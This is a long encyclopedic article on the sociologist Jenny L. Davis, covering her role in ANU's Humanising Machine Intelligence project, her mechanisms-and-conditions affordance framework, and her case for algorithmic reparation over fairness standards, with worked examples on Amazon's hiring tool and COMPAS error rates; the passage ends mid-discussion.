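# Jenny L. Davis and the Humanising Machine Intelligence project at the Australian National University

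## The ANU project and Davis's position in it, 2018 to 2024

Jenny L. Davis is a sociologist of technology who holds the Gertrude Conaway Vanderbilt Chair at Vanderbilt University in Tennessee. Between 2017 and 2024 she worked at the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra, where she helped lead Humanising Machine Intelligence (HMI), an ANU-funded project in which philosophers, computer scientists and social scientists studied the ethics and politics of artificial intelligence. Much of their work concerned machine learning, in which engineers build a computer system by fitting it to data instead of writing its rules by hand. For instance, a lender can fit a program to records of past loans and then use it to score new applicants.

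Davis came to this subject from social psychology. According to her *CV*, she received her doctorate in sociology from Texas A&M University in 2013, held a postdoctoral post in a social psychology laboratory there, and taught for three years at James Madison University in Virginia before joining ANU as a lecturer in 2017. She became a senior lecturer in 2020 and an associate professor in 2022. *Jenny Davis*, a Policy Forum biography from her Canberra years, lists her subjects as status, stigma, identity, technology and the politics of digital design. Across these subjects, she is interested in how a person's place in society affects their dealings with other people and with things. With the sociologist Tony Love, for example, she studied role-taking, which means imagining oneself in another person's position to work out what they think and feel.

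Some of Davis's technology research at ANU was separate from HMI. Her role-taking research had its own ANU grant of $449,000 from 2018. The Australian Research Council, the national funding body, provided a further $359,000 for a study of ethics in the digital design industry between 2019 and 2023. Davis began her main theoretical work before she moved to Canberra. It concerns affordances, the ways a technology's features shape, but do not determine, what people do with it and what results.

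### From a small grant to a Grand Challenge

In 2018 ANU's Research School of Social Sciences gave $17,000 to seven people for a forerunner of HMI called "The Ethics of AI, and the AI of Ethics". The group included Davis and Seth Lazar, a moral and political philosopher then known mainly for his work on the ethics of war. Katie Steele and Sylvie Thiébaux, who were also in the group, became HMI investigators too. The other members were Genevieve Bell, Renee Bolinger and Robert Williamson. The same school gave Davis and others, including the computer scientist Lexing Xie, $20,000 that year to develop tools for studying bots on social media. Lazar and Xie were the two people who would later lead HMI.

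HMI's large grant came from the ANU Grand Challenges scheme, which funds researchers from different disciplines to work on one big problem. On 19 September 2018, four teams pitched their ideas in Canberra for a single award. A blogger who attended wrote in Higher Education Whisperer's *Humanising Machine Intelligence* (2018) that HMI went first and seemed to share some aspects of ANU's existing 3A Institute (3Ai). The two became partners for at least some purposes, and 3Ai jointly ran an HMI workshop on morality and machine intelligence in August 2019. The ANU School of Philosophy published a notice titled *2018 Grand Challenge* (2018) on 3 October, which suggests that HMI won within a fortnight of the pitch.

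The project launched publicly on 9 August 2019, ten months after the award. According to the ANU School of Philosophy's announcement, the Vice-Chancellor, Brian Schmidt, opened the project and the philosopher of technology Shannon Vallor gave the keynote. The gap between award and launch probably explains why sources date HMI differently. Xie has said that it formed in 2018, while a prospectus for doctoral students from ANU (2020) gives 2019 as its start.

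At the launch, ANU promised over $1.5 million a year for at least the next three years, or a minimum of about $4.5 million. Davis puts the whole grant at $5.5 million for 2018 to 2023. Lazar gives the same total in his *Curriculum Vitae*, specifies Australian dollars and lists it as internal university funding. The figures are compatible because the first is a yearly rate with a guaranteed minimum term and the second is a total for the life of the grant. At the launch rate, $5.5 million would last a little over three and a half years, so spending either started slowly or slowed later. The grant was more than 300 times the size of its forerunner.

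### Why a society has to choose

When Lazar set out the case for the project at its launch, he described AI as a technology for making decisions based on a picture of the world and a set of goals. In machine learning the picture comes from data, and data from an unjust society can carry the injustice into the system. The goals come from whoever decides what the system should achieve. A designer has to supply both. Even the lender's program needs a definition of a good loan, and any definition favours some applicants over others. In this sense, machine intelligence "cannot be morally neutral", as the project's founding statement puts it in ANU's *Humanising Machine Intelligence*.

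If neutrality is impossible, somebody chooses the values, and Lazar next addressed who that should be. ANU had advertised the project as one about "Australian values", which raises the question of whose values those are. Lazar replied that he did not presuppose a single set. He argued that Australians disagree about morality and settle their disagreements through the democratic process, by which he meant deliberation, public discussion, press scrutiny and review as well as voting. He said the values in machines should also come from that process and be "democratically legitimate". He wanted the work done early, because trial and error with such systems could end in catastrophe.

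The first half of this argument is persuasive, but the second leaves more open than it seems to. Democratic argument produces laws and compromises that are often vague, whereas Lazar himself wanted values in a form that a computer can act on. HMI knew about this gap. In its 2020 prospectus, it distinguished just power, which does the right things, from legitimate power, which also responds appropriately to the will of the governed. A system could have one quality without the other. HMI also left open whether designers of autonomous systems should try to approximate moral truth or give due weight to disagreement. This matters because, if there is a moral truth to approximate, a majority can get it wrong, and democratic approval would not make the resulting system a good one.

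Philosophers could work on these questions and engineers on the code, but two other parts of the plan needed social scientists. First, the founding statement required designers to understand how their own perspectives reflect power and prejudice, which takes more than reflection. It takes evidence about how a society distributes advantage. Second, the HMI team argued in the prospectus that a system that would be morally perfect in a vacuum may turn out very bad once people use it, because people have predictable biases and moral failings. People who leave moral decisions to software might also lose moral skill, the practised ability to make good moral judgements. Human–computer interaction was already a large research field, but the team expected to bring something new to it by combining philosophy with sociology and social psychology, both of which Davis had trained in.

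Under this plan, the sociologist mostly supplies knowledge about people that others use to build better machines. Davis later called for more than this, most clearly in her work on algorithmic reparation, the proposal that algorithms be designed, judged or withdrawn to redress structural inequality.

### The project at work

By August 2020 HMI had ten chief investigators, nine research fellows and three doctoral students. They met every week, alternating between a public seminar and working groups on four themes. One group studied how governments and companies exercise power through data and AI. Another studied personalisation, including YouTube's recommendations and how platforms distribute attention. A third asked how to build moral considerations into machines that act without a human supervisor, such as autonomous vehicles. The fourth studied human–AI interaction. For each theme, HMI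 planned to identify the problem, answer the philosophical and technical questions behind it, and only then design something.

ANU's launch announcement mentioned philosophers, social scientists and computer scientists. The project expanded into law in May 2020, when the public lawyer Will Bateman joined as a chief investigator, as Neilson (2020) reported in *Law scholar named chief investigator of AI project*. HMI also sought partners outside the university. It signed a research agreement with the Gradient Institute, a non-profit organisation for ethical machine learning, according to *designing moral machine intelligence*, a page from MINT Lab, the research group that Lazar later set up.

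One of the project's early collective products was policy advice to the Australian Human Rights Commission, which had published a discussion paper on human rights and technology and asked for comments. Digital Watch's *Australian Human Rights Commission explores human rights implications of AI* summarised the paper's three principles: AI should comply with human rights law, its use should minimise harm, and there should be accountability for how people use it. The first proposal on the Commission's *Human Rights and Technology Project Discussion Paper Submission Form* (2020) was for a national strategy on new technologies that would promote responsible innovation, protect human rights, put resources into national leadership on AI and promote effective regulation.

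The Australian Academy of Science responded to the Commission's paper on 23 March 2020, with advice from HMI, its own fellows and two of its national committees. In its *Submission* (2020), the Academy supported the paper's direction but asked for clearer definitions and more thought about indirect consequences, for example for scientific research. The two requests are plausibly connected, because a legal duty that attaches to "AI" applies to whatever the definition of AI covers, and a loose definition could include a good deal of ordinary statistical research that threatens nobody's rights.

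This was friendly criticism from a scientific body, and little of it can safely be attributed to Davis's sociology. Her CV lists the submission as joint work with Lazar, the philosopher Claire Benn, the political scientist Toni Erskine, Chelle Adamson, Michael Barber, Williamson, 3Ai and the Academy, and her own share cannot be identified among so many contributors. Lazar and Williamson had already made a submission to government with the Academy the year before, on a national ethics framework for AI, and Lazar does not name Davis in connection with it.

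### Davis's posts and the change of leadership

In the grants section of her CV, Davis describes her role in HMI from 2018 to 2023 as "Chief Investigator, Deputy Director and Social Science Lead". In the university leadership section, she lists "Deputy Director, Social Science" for 2021 to 2024 and membership of HMI's executive committee, as a chief investigator, for 2021 to 2023.

The grant entry most likely lists every title Davis held during the grant. It names Xie as director and Lazar as one of the investigators, which was not the original arrangement. On this reading, Davis was a chief investigator on the original grant and deputy director only from 2021. She gives no separate dates for the title of social science lead. In Australia, a chief investigator shares formal responsibility for a grant, and HMI had ten of them in 2020, so that title alone does not set Davis apart. As deputy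 director, however, she was a sociologist second in charge of a project whose other investigators were mostly philosophers and computer scientists.

Lazar led HMI from 2018 to 2021 and stepped down, by his own account, to take up an Australian Research Council research fellowship. The fellowship project began in April 2022, and that month the ANU School of Philosophy's *Congratulations to Seth Lazar!* (2022) called him HMI's "Founding Lead". Xie succeeded him, with the title of director. The change happened in 2021, going by Lazar's dates and the start of Davis's deputy directorship, though neither gives a month.

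The project grew under Xie. UT Austin's announcement of her May 2023 talk, *Humanising Machine Intelligence at the Australian National University* (2023), described HMI as having more than 40 academics, postdoctoral researchers and doctoral students, up from 22 in the summer of 2020. Her examples were mostly from computing. One team had analysed over 100,000 accounts of everyday moral dilemmas from a Reddit forum to see which subjects people argue about and how far they agree in their verdicts. HMI also made small grants, and the MINT Lab reported one for robots that avoid capturing sensitive information in public places. Other work linked to the project had outside funding, such as the study of moral skill that the Templeton World Charity Foundation, in *Moral Skill and Artificial Intelligence*, described as a partnership with HMI.

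In these years the project's members also became prominent at the Association for Computing Machinery's Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), a main venue for research on the social effects of algorithms. Lazar was one of four general chairs of the 2022 meeting. Davis gave an invited tutorial there called "Contesting Fairness", became an area chair the same year, and published at the conference in 2022, 2023 and 2025. It is an unusual place for a sociologist to publish, and its readers are often the people who build algorithmic systems.

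### After the grant

Davis left for Vanderbilt as HMI's funding ran out. Her CV dates the Vanderbilt chair from 2024. By 1 March that year, Vanderbilt University had announced in *Center for Democracy and Technology names two VU Faculty to 2024-2026 fellows* (2024) that the Center, a Washington non-profit organisation for civil rights in the digital age, had made her a fellow. She remains an honorary professor at ANU. Her Vanderbilt staff profile, *Jenny Davis*, lists her as a former deputy director of HMI and as co-director of Vanderbilt's AI Grand Challenge.

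It is less clear what became of HMI after its grant ended in 2023. Davis's deputy directorship ended in 2024. Xie now directs the ANU Integrated AI Network, which shares some of HMI's concerns. *Welcome to the ANU Integrated Artificial Intelligence Network* lists moral skill under human–machine interaction and includes themes for regulation and for ethics. But the network also covers climate science, biomedicine, robotics and art, and its stated purpose is to use AI on social and scientific problems as much as to question it. ANU does not present the network as HMI under a new name, and *About Lexing Xie, Integrated AI's Director* does not mention HMI. Lazar took much of the philosophy into the Machine Intelligence and Normative Theory (MINT) Lab, which he launched at ANU in 2022. He lists a professorship at Johns Hopkins University from 2026.

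## The affordance framework and its use on machine learning, 2016 to 2025

Davis brought to HMI a theory she had mostly worked out before the project began. It grew from a student's question in class about how a wooden privacy fence differs from a rope around a property, since both keep people out. The class concluded that the fence works like an order and the rope like a polite request. In February 2015, Davis turned this answer into a short list of the ways technologies influence people, posted it on the sociology site The Society Pages, and asked readers to improve it.

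### How, for whom and under what circumstances

In Kevin Laddapong's interview *Jenny L. Davis on her book, How Artifacts Afford*, Davis traced the word "affordance" to the psychologist J. J. Gibson, who had studied how pilots in the Second World War dealt with their aircraft. Gibson used it for a direct relationship between an organism and its environment. Donald Norman gave the word a practical use in design in the 1980s, arguing that designers should communicate, through an object, how people ought to use it. Many digital media researchers then adopted it because it let them say that technology influences people without saying that it controls them.

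In *Theorizing Affordances*, Davis and Chouinard (2016) accepted three criticisms of the resulting literature. Scholars defined "affordance" inconsistently. They assumed that an object either affords an action or does not, which leaves no way to distinguish the fence from the rope. They also neglected differences between the people who use an object. Davis is the article's only link to HMI.

Davis and Chouinard replaced the single verb "afford" with six verbs, which they called mechanisms. Four come from the 2015 post, and they added "discourage" and "refuse".

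| Mechanism | Effect of the feature | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Pushes a person towards an action they can easily avoid | An optional field on an online form |
| Demand | Makes use of the technology depend on an action | A field with a red star, without which the form will not go through |
| Encourage | Makes an action easy and appealing | A prominent box on a social media page with the prompt "What's on your mind?" |
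| Discourage | Leaves an action possible but awkward | A cancellation link several menus deep |
| Refuse | Blocks an action | A cash machine that rejects a wrong PIN |
| Allow | Permits an action without pushing either way | A coffee machine that will run water through the same pod twice |

The verbs describe degrees of pressure, not intentions, and even a demand can fail. In 2015 Davis gave the example of an iPhone owner who "jailbreaks" the phone to escape Apple's control over its software.

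Nathan Jurgenson, who had written a paper with Davis the year before, read the post and asked for whom a request is a request and not a demand. In the 2016 article, the answer depends on three conditions. Perception is what a person knows about a technology's functions. A phone's setting for larger text only helps an owner who knows it exists. Dexterity is the skill and capacity to operate the technology. A small on-screen keyboard suits most people but is unusable for someone whose hands shake. Cultural and institutional legitimacy is the support a person has from others in using the technology. An office thermostat may allow a manager to change the temperature but discourage a junior employee who understands it equally well, because only the manager is permitted to touch it.

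Davis expanded the model in *How Artifacts Afford* (MIT Press, 2020), published during HMI's early years. She now called it the mechanisms and conditions framework and kept its six verbs and three conditions. The book added a longer history of the concept, a set of companion methods and a position on responsibility. In one of these methods, the app walkthrough, a researcher goes through an app's registration, everyday use and account closure, noting the assumptions about users built into it.

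Davis's position on responsibility, which she took from the psychologist Ernst Schraube, is called "materialized action". It holds that designers and companies put their values into what they build, and that people and things go on shaping each other afterwards, but that only people can be responsible for the results. Bruno Latour, by contrast, had divided responsibility for a shooting between the person and the gun. Davis's framework is therefore political from the start. In a summary named after Davis's book, *How Artifacts Afford*, the Microsoft sociologist Iga Kozlowska (2021) quotes Davis's expectation that, if nobody intervenes, technologies "will arc toward privilege and normality".

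### Where practitioners place responsibility

If only people can be responsible, the next question is which people. Orr and Davis (2020), in *Attributions of ethical responsibility by Artificial Intelligence practitioners*, asked 21 people who built AI systems in Australia. Will Orr was a postgraduate student in Davis's department at ANU. The paper lists no HMI funding, so it is linked to the project only by Davis's authorship and the overlap in dates.

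Seven of the practitioners worked mainly in universities, seven in the public sector and seven in private companies. Their products included government chatbots, self-driving cars and autonomous weapons. About three quarters were men and about 85% were white. The interviews lasted 48 minutes on average. The researchers left "ethics" undefined to hear what practitioners meant by it. Orr and Davis each drafted themes from the transcripts, then agreed on a common set. Orr coded all the material and Davis checked sample passages.

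The practitioners assigned responsibility to every stage of a product's life, and much of it to lawmakers, employers and clients, who set the limits of the work. The law usually came first, and one public-sector interviewee called the ethical question "so nebulous that it's nice to think about". Another interviewee, from a private company, praised the employer's ethics and the motto behind them but could not remember what the motto's letters stood for.

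The practitioners accepted some responsibility, because clients told them what to build but rarely understood how, which left those decisions to them. Many of the decisions were mundane, and for one academic the choice of method could depend on having only an afternoon to spare instead of a week. Once a product was in use, the practitioners assigned part of the responsibility to its users, and one compared the work to making a gun that someone else fires. They assigned another part to the machine, which might develop in ways nobody had foreseen.

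Orr and Davis noted that the gun comparison contradicts the materialized action view. They were reporting practitioners' beliefs, which they concluded rule out any simple account of who is to blame when a system goes wrong. The study relied on volunteers' descriptions of their own work and included no clients, lawmakers or users who might contradict them, so it is weak evidence of how practitioners behave. It does suggest how good intentions get lost, since a data scientist can turn a profit target into code far more easily than a motto. One interviewee described executives who did not understand their data scientists' models and wanted only the most profit.

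### From coffee machines to machine learning

Researchers call this loss the principles-to-practice gap, meaning that stated ethical principles fail to carry through into the systems that get built. Davis offered her framework as a remedy and presented it to people who build machine learning systems. Her CV lists a 2021 talk on affordances and human–AI interaction at Data61, an Australian research organisation. In 2022 she gave a keynote, *'Affordances' for Machine Learning*, at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine learning conferences. In it, she critically analysed a single system and then imagined a redesign of it.

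The next year, Davis reused the title for a FAccT paper, *'Affordances' for Machine Learning* (2023). The paper covers three cases, from work, policing and housing justice, and in it she wrote that her approach "bridges this gap". She was HMI's deputy director when she presented both.

The framework is harder to apply in settings like these because the technology affects people who don't use it. The person who uses a coffee machine is also the person it affects, but a hiring program used by a recruiter affects the applicant. When police officers use a crime forecast, residents of the area see more police. A landlord may read a score about a tenant who does not know that the score exists. "For whom" therefore has to include people who never use the system. Davis's definition of affordance allows this, since it covers a technology's social effects as well as its direct uses.

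An invented example from housing shows how an analysis works. A landlord buys software that scores applicants from 0 to 100 and closes any application that scores below 60. Its makers trained it on records of past tenancies, and it lowers the score of anyone a landlord has ever tried to evict in court, even if the court dismissed the case.

The feature to examine is the use of eviction filings together with the cut-off. An applicant with no filing scores 70, and the software allows the application to proceed. An otherwise identical applicant with a dismissed case scores 55, and the software refuses the application. The software encourages the landlord to reject quickly, which takes no effort, and discourages a second look, which requires reopening the file by hand. The framework's conditions help explain why the refusal holds. The applicant may not know about the score (perception) and may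 lack the skill to get a court record corrected (dexterity). The landlord also has recognised authority to choose a tenant, and the procedure has no place for the applicant's explanation (legitimacy).

A redesign could count only the eviction cases that landlords won, which would restore this applicant's score to 70. It could also remove the automatic closure and send low scores to the landlord with the applicant's explanation attached. The software would then discourage the tenancy without refusing it. A more ambitious redesign could use the same court records to show tenants which landlords file for eviction most often. This would make the software serve tenants, while a fairer formula would leave the landlord's power over applicants unchanged.

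The analysis is more useful than a general complaint about bias because it identifies a feature, a person and an effect, each of which suggests something to change. But it is not enough to determine which redesign is right, or whether landlords should score people at all. Davis needed a view of justice to answer those questions, and she set one out in her work on algorithmic reparation.

### Does the framework close the gap?

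Whether the framework helps depends on why principles get lost. If designers fail to foresee how a system will affect people unlike themselves, it should, because it makes them consider those effects. One of Orr and Davis's interviewees admitted that designers often make trade-offs "naively", from their own experience. If clients and executives set the goals and designers lack the standing to object, a better vocabulary will change much less. The interviews support both explanations.

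No published study appears to have compared what design teams built with and without the framework. Davis's three cases show what an analyst can do with it, but they don't show that a team with a deadline would build something different. Kozlowska argued that the framework could save developers time overall by streamlining planning and evaluation. She guided AI projects inside Microsoft, so she was well placed to judge, but she gave no measurements.

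Other researchers have adopted the framework's vocabulary. *Constraining Participation* (2024) applies it to the features through which chatbot users give feedback, which developers can use to train their models. *Characterizing and modeling harms from interactions with design patterns in AI interfaces* (2024) calls the framework well suited to AI systems, and gives users' technical literacy and the difference between high-pressure and low-pressure environments as examples of conditions. These papers show that researchers other than Davis can use the framework, but the gap is a problem in development, and they don't show whether developers can use it.

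Two analysts might also classify the same feature differently. A reader on The Society Pages asked in 2015 whether there was any objective standard for deciding which category an affordance belongs to. Davis wrote, for example, that a Keurig coffee machine demands Keurig pods, but an analyst could just as well say that it refuses all other pods. Some overlap is intended, since the mechanisms lie on what Kozlowska calls a "porous continuum".

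Researchers have a standard way to test this. Two people classify the same items separately, and a statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects their agreement for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

*What We Talk About When We Talk About Frameworks in HCI* (2026) examined papers on human–computer interaction. Two coders sorted the papers by how each engaged with the term "framework", and they agreed on 85.6%. Their kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was about 0.78. Together, these figures imply that the coders would have agreed on about 35% by chance. For ambiguous papers, agreement was 73.7% and kappa was 0.66.

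No comparable figures seem to exist for the six mechanisms. A fair test would have to specify the person and the circumstances as well as the feature. Otherwise one analyst might have a novice in mind and the other an expert, and their disagreement would be expected under the framework. Disagreement about the same applicant, landlord and cut-off would count more against the framework. Orr and Davis reported full consensus in their interview study, but that cannot replace such a test, because Davis was checking passages that Orr had already coded, and the categories were different.

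A disagreement might help a design team by bringing assumptions into the open, but it is more of a problem for the public use that Davis has in mind. She told Laddapong that ordinary people could use the vocabulary to show "unambiguously" what harm a technology does and how the harm is distributed. A company could dispute their account if it can plausibly relabel a refusal as mere discouragement.

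### Is "gap" the right word?

Two years after writing that her framework bridged the gap, Davis questioned the metaphor of a gap. In *The Gaps that Never Were*, Ruster and Davis (2025) observed that the field had produced many toolkits, guidelines and frameworks for bridging it, but the problem persisted. The paper continues a question from Davis's HMI years, but it is not a product of the project, since HMI's grant had ended by then and Davis was at Vanderbilt.

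Ruster and Davis treated the metaphor as an artefact, much as Davis had treated coffee machines, and asked what its features imply. A gap with a bridge across it suggests that principles and practices are separate, that the path from one to the other is straight, and that neither side moves. They compared this picture with fieldwork in three startups that had AI in their portfolios and were reworking both their principles and their practices. The picture fitted badly because in these companies principles and practices were integrated, work on them did not run in one direction, and values changed with time and circumstance.

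The fieldwork covered only three organisations, and companies already revising their principles are where one would most expect principles and practices to be close. The interviewee who could not recall the company motto may have worked somewhere quite different. Principles and practices can also match without good results. If a company rewrites its principles to suit a product it has already built, the people whom the old principles protected may be worse off. The fieldwork is therefore better evidence against the metaphor than against the existence of the failure. It counts against Davis's wording in 2023 more than against her framework, which a team could use repeatedly as a product changes.

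*Responsible AI* (2026) still uses the older language, describing the gap as persistent despite over 160 published sets of ethical principles. But it too attributes the gap to a conceptual error, the belief that organisations can permanently settle the best trade-off between value and responsibility, when they have to keep managing the tension between them.

*Beyond the principle-practice gap* (Do-Ngoc and Carmel, 2026) cites Ruster and Davis for the idea that principles and practices shape each other, and adds evidence from another field. Do-Ngoc and Carmel interviewed 14 people who work on AI systems against human trafficking, in police, commercial, research and survivor-support settings. The interviewees broadly share a moral purpose, so indifference is a poor explanation for what goes wrong. The study found that profession and institution affected which problems people recognised as ethical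 and which they could act on. Many of the decisions looked purely technical. For example, developers may treat certain features of escort advertisements as signs of trafficking, although the same features occur in advertisements for consensual sex work.

Some concerns made it into the systems, while others were scaled back, postponed or lost, even where people's commitments were sincere. This supports Ruster and Davis's account of how principles develop, but also confirms that the loss is real, whatever it is called. It also suggests that Davis's conditions could apply to designers as well as to the users in her examples. A designer may perceive a harm and have the skill to prevent it but lack the institutional legitimacy to do so.

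## The case against algorithmic fairness, 2021 to 2026

Davis's affordance framework lacked a view of justice, which she developed with Apryl Williams, a scholar of digital culture at the University of Michigan, and the computer scientist Michael Yang. *Algorithmic Reparation* (Davis, Williams and Yang, 2021) argued that fairness is the wrong goal for machine learning in an unequal society. It proposed building, judging and, where necessary, abolishing algorithms to redress inequality.

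They criticised fair machine learning, the research field that defines fairness mathematically and adjusts systems to meet the definition. They called its aims laudable but said its methods consistently fall short because the data come from an unequal society. Some of the resulting errors are easy to miss. For instance, a program may use arrests as a measure of crime, although arrests also depend on where police patrol. It may also record a difference between two groups accurately but treat it as natural when oppression produced it.

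### Three standards of fairness

Davis and her co-authors took their account of the field from a 2018 review by Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel, which describes three standards of fairness. Under anti-classification, a program may not use protected characteristics such as race or gender, or other data that stand in for them, as a postcode can for race.

Classification parity requires a program to perform equally well, by some chosen measure, for every group. For a program that predicts reoffending, the measure might be the false positive rate (the share of people who do not reoffend whom it flags as high risk) or the false negative rate (the share of people who do reoffend whom it fails to flag). Another version, demographic parity, requires the program to flag the same proportion of each group, regardless of its errors.

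Calibration requires a score to mean the same thing for everyone who receives it. If 60% of white defendants with a certain score reoffend, 60% of Black defendants with that score should too.

*Algorithmic Reparation* argues that all three standards rest on "algorithmic idealism", the assumption that society is basically a meritocracy in which biased people and faulty statistics cause the unfairness. Removing the bias would be enough if that were true, but the paper rejects the assumption. It calls for equity instead of equality, meaning that resources should go to people according to need and past disadvantage, so a reparative algorithm deliberately favours some groups.

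Davis and her co-authors used Intersectionality to decide which groups to consider. This is the view that inequalities such as race, class and gender are systemic and cannot be understood separately. It began in legal scholarship as a response to laws that overlooked people who belonged to two disadvantaged groups at once, such as Black women. For example, a hypothetical hiring program might shortlist 20 of 100 Black women, 80 of 100 Black men, 80 of 100 white women and 20 of 100 white men. It would then have shortlisted half the women, half the men, half the Black applicants and half the white applicants. Separate checks on gender and race would find nothing wrong, even though a Black woman had only a quarter of a Black man's chance of being shortlisted.

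An engineer could catch this by checking all four groups. For Davis and her co-authors, intersectionality also meant paying attention to the institutions that produced the disadvantage, and treating the people who live with it as having knowledge that designers lack.

### Amazon's hiring tool

Davis and her co-authors argue against anti-classification using the example of a recruitment program that Amazon developed in 2014. The company wanted to find good candidates efficiently and avoid bias against women, so it removed applicants' social identity from consideration. By 2015 the program was consistently scoring men higher, having learned from ten years of Amazon's employment data, in which most employees were men. It marked applicants down for a degree from a women's college or membership of a women's organisation. Amazon tried to correct the program, but it kept using new stand-ins for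 gender, and the company eventually retired it.

Davis and colleagues proposed a redesign that would make gender a main variable. The program would raise the scores of women, trans and non-binary applicants, and might lower scores for stereotypical signs of white, cisgender masculinity. It would also adjust for combinations of gender with age, race and disability. Davis and colleagues expected the effects to spread, because a more varied workforce would make technology careers look normal to people who now seldom enter them. If a company could not achieve this, they thought it should not use machine learning to hire.

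The case is strong evidence against relying on hiding gender from a program, but weaker evidence for the redesign, which nobody had tried. Raising women's scores would get more of them interviews, but it would not change who conducts the interviews or who is promoted later. Johnson (2023), in *Getting Beyond 'Minimizing Harms' of Algorithmic Systems*, made a similar point from a sympathetic position. He thought that encoding difference would describe reality better, but that gender equity needs an overhaul of how power and opportunity work across the technology sector.

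### COMPAS and the arithmetic of error

The second case is COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed its scores in Broward County, Florida. Black defendants who did not reoffend were more likely than white ones to have received a high score, and white defendants who reoffended were more likely than Black ones to have received a low score. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that the program was calibrated, meaning that Black and white defendants rated high-risk were equally likely to reoffend.

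Both sides can be right, as an invented example shows. Groups A and B have 1,000 people each, and 400 people reoffend in group A and 200 in group B. In both groups, 60% of the people the program flags as high risk reoffend, as do 10% of the rest. These figures determine how many people the program flags. If it flags F people in group A, then 0.6F + 0.1(1,000 − F) = 400, so F is 600. The same calculation gives 200 for group B.

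| | Group A | Group B | Group A, higher threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| People flagged | 600 | 200 | 300 |
| Flagged people who reoffend | 360 (60%) | 120 (60%) | 240 (80%) |
| Unflagged people who reoffend | 40 (10%) | 80 (10%) | 160 (23%) |
| False positive rate | 240 of 600 (40%) | 80 of 800 (10%) | 60 of 600 (10%) |
| False negative rate | 40 of 400 (10%) | 80 of 200 (40%) | 160 of 400 (40%) |

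The flag means the same thing in both groups, yet a person in group A who will not reoffend is four times as likely to receive one. This is not a programming mistake. Where p is the share of a group that reoffends and v is the share of flagged people who do,

false positive rate = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − v) ÷ v] × (1 − false negative rate)

If v is the same in both groups and p differs, the groups cannot have both the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate, unless the program never flags anyone wrongly or never catches a reoffender.

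*Algorithmic Reparation* calls Northpointe's defence inadequate on both technical and social grounds. Its technical objection is that the program's error rates differ between groups. The authors were too quick here, because when groups reoffend at different rates, a useful but imperfect program must fail either Northpointe's standard or the standard of equal error rates. Their social argument still holds, because mathematics cannot determine which failure is worse. That depends on what a flag does to a person and on why the groups' rates of reoffending differ.

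A court could respond by raising the threshold for group A, as the last column of the table shows. Suppose the 600 flagged people in group A consist of 300 with the highest scores, of whom 80% reoffend, and 300 with lower scores, of whom 40% do. If the court flags only the first 300, both error rates match group B's. The 300 people no longer flagged include 180 who would not have reoffended, but also 120 who do. The flag also stops meaning the same thing in both groups, since 80% of flagged people in group A reoffend, against 60% in group B. The program might still flag someone in group B whose risk is 40%, but not someone in group A with the same risk.

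Whether the benefits of the change outweigh its harms depends partly on how accurately the data measure reoffending. If police patrol group A more heavily, some of its 400 recorded reoffenders committed offences that would have gone undetected in group B. If there were 100 such people, group A's reoffending rate, measured on the same basis as group B's, would be 30%, and some of the 120 apparent misses would not be misses. The paper cites research on over-policing to support this reading but does not estimate how much of the gap it explains in Broward County. It also does not weigh the interests of crime victims, many of whom may live in the communities the redesign is meant to protect.

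Their own proposal goes further than equalising errors between groups. They suggested a higher risk threshold for Black defendants, easier access to bail and parole, and statistical adjustments for over-policing. They wanted such tools to protect poor Black men above other groups, because prison does compounding damage to them, their families and their neighbourhoods. They did not specify how far these adjustments should go, so a designer who accepts the proposal still has to decide whether to flag 300 people in group A, or 200, or nobody.

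### A reply from fairness research

Many fairness researchers would dispute the charge that they ignore identity. *Affirmative Algorithms* (2020), a legal analysis of fairness methods, reports a consensus in machine learning that the best remedy for bias is awareness of protected groups. The leading methods use race or gender to correct for bias, and an engineer cannot measure classification parity without knowing who belongs to which group. On this view, Amazon's failure counts against a standard that the field had largely abandoned and is weak evidence against other fairness standards.

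Corbett-Davies and Goel also drew a different lesson from the faults they found, arguing that designers should usually estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and treat people with similar risk alike. In the invented example, they would object to flagging one person with a 40% risk but not another with the same risk. Davis and her co-authors would answer that the two risks, though numerically equal, are not really alike if policing produced one of them.

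One of the successes that *Algorithmic Reparation* cites supports the fairness researchers. The Algorithmic Justice League, a campaigning organisation, audited commercial facial recognition and found that it worked less well for some groups than for others. Several companies then improved their accuracy for dark-skinned women. This moved them towards equal error rates, a kind of remedy that the article says invariably falls short. The League also joined campaigns against any police use of facial recognition. The reparative view has more to add there, because a system can be equally accurate for all groups and still be one that police should not have.

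In some settings the two approaches recommend the same thing. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025) cites work on predicting cancer risk, where including demographic data can adjust for past underdiagnosis in minority groups. This makes the prediction more accurate and gives more people access to screening. Cases like hiring and bail are harder, because helping one group disadvantages another.

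### Who owes what, and to whom

Reparation normally requires a wrongdoer, a victim and a demonstrable link between them. Germany could pay war reparations because everyone knew who had fought the war. Structural inequality has no single wrongdoer, so some political theorists resist applying the term to it. Davis and her co-authors accepted that the term fits poorly but concluded that it should be used anyway. They argued that if harm spreads through institutions, language and everyday habits, a remedy that depends on identifying a culprit will miss most of it.

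This answers the objection to the word better than it answers the question of who would bear the burden. In both of their cases, someone plausibly owes redress, since Amazon made the hiring decisions in its records and the state runs the police. But the main burden of the redesigned program would fall on an applicant who loses an interview, rather than on Amazon, and that applicant may have had no part in the company's past hiring.

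The law is a more immediate obstacle. *Affirmative Algorithms* warned that US courts would probably treat the leading fairness methods as a form of affirmative action and apply strict scrutiny, their most demanding constitutional test. The warning covers ordinary fairness methods as well as reparative ones, so the law gives no clear reason to prefer the ordinary ones. Reparation is more open to legal challenge, though, because it openly favours particular groups. Since 1991 federal law has also barred employers from adjusting employment test scores by race or sex, which could well rule out the Amazon redesign. In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious university admissions. Davis and her co-authors named the law as a barrier and called for discrimination policy to change, but left the details for later.

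They also predicted resistance from people who believe society is already meritocratic. Lima and colleagues tested public opinion in two experiments with 1,193 participants, one on hiring and one on bail. Each participant read about an algorithm. Some were told that it favoured historically marginalised groups, some that it favoured privileged groups and some that it treated everyone equally, while the rest were not told whom it favoured. The descriptions did not name any specific group.

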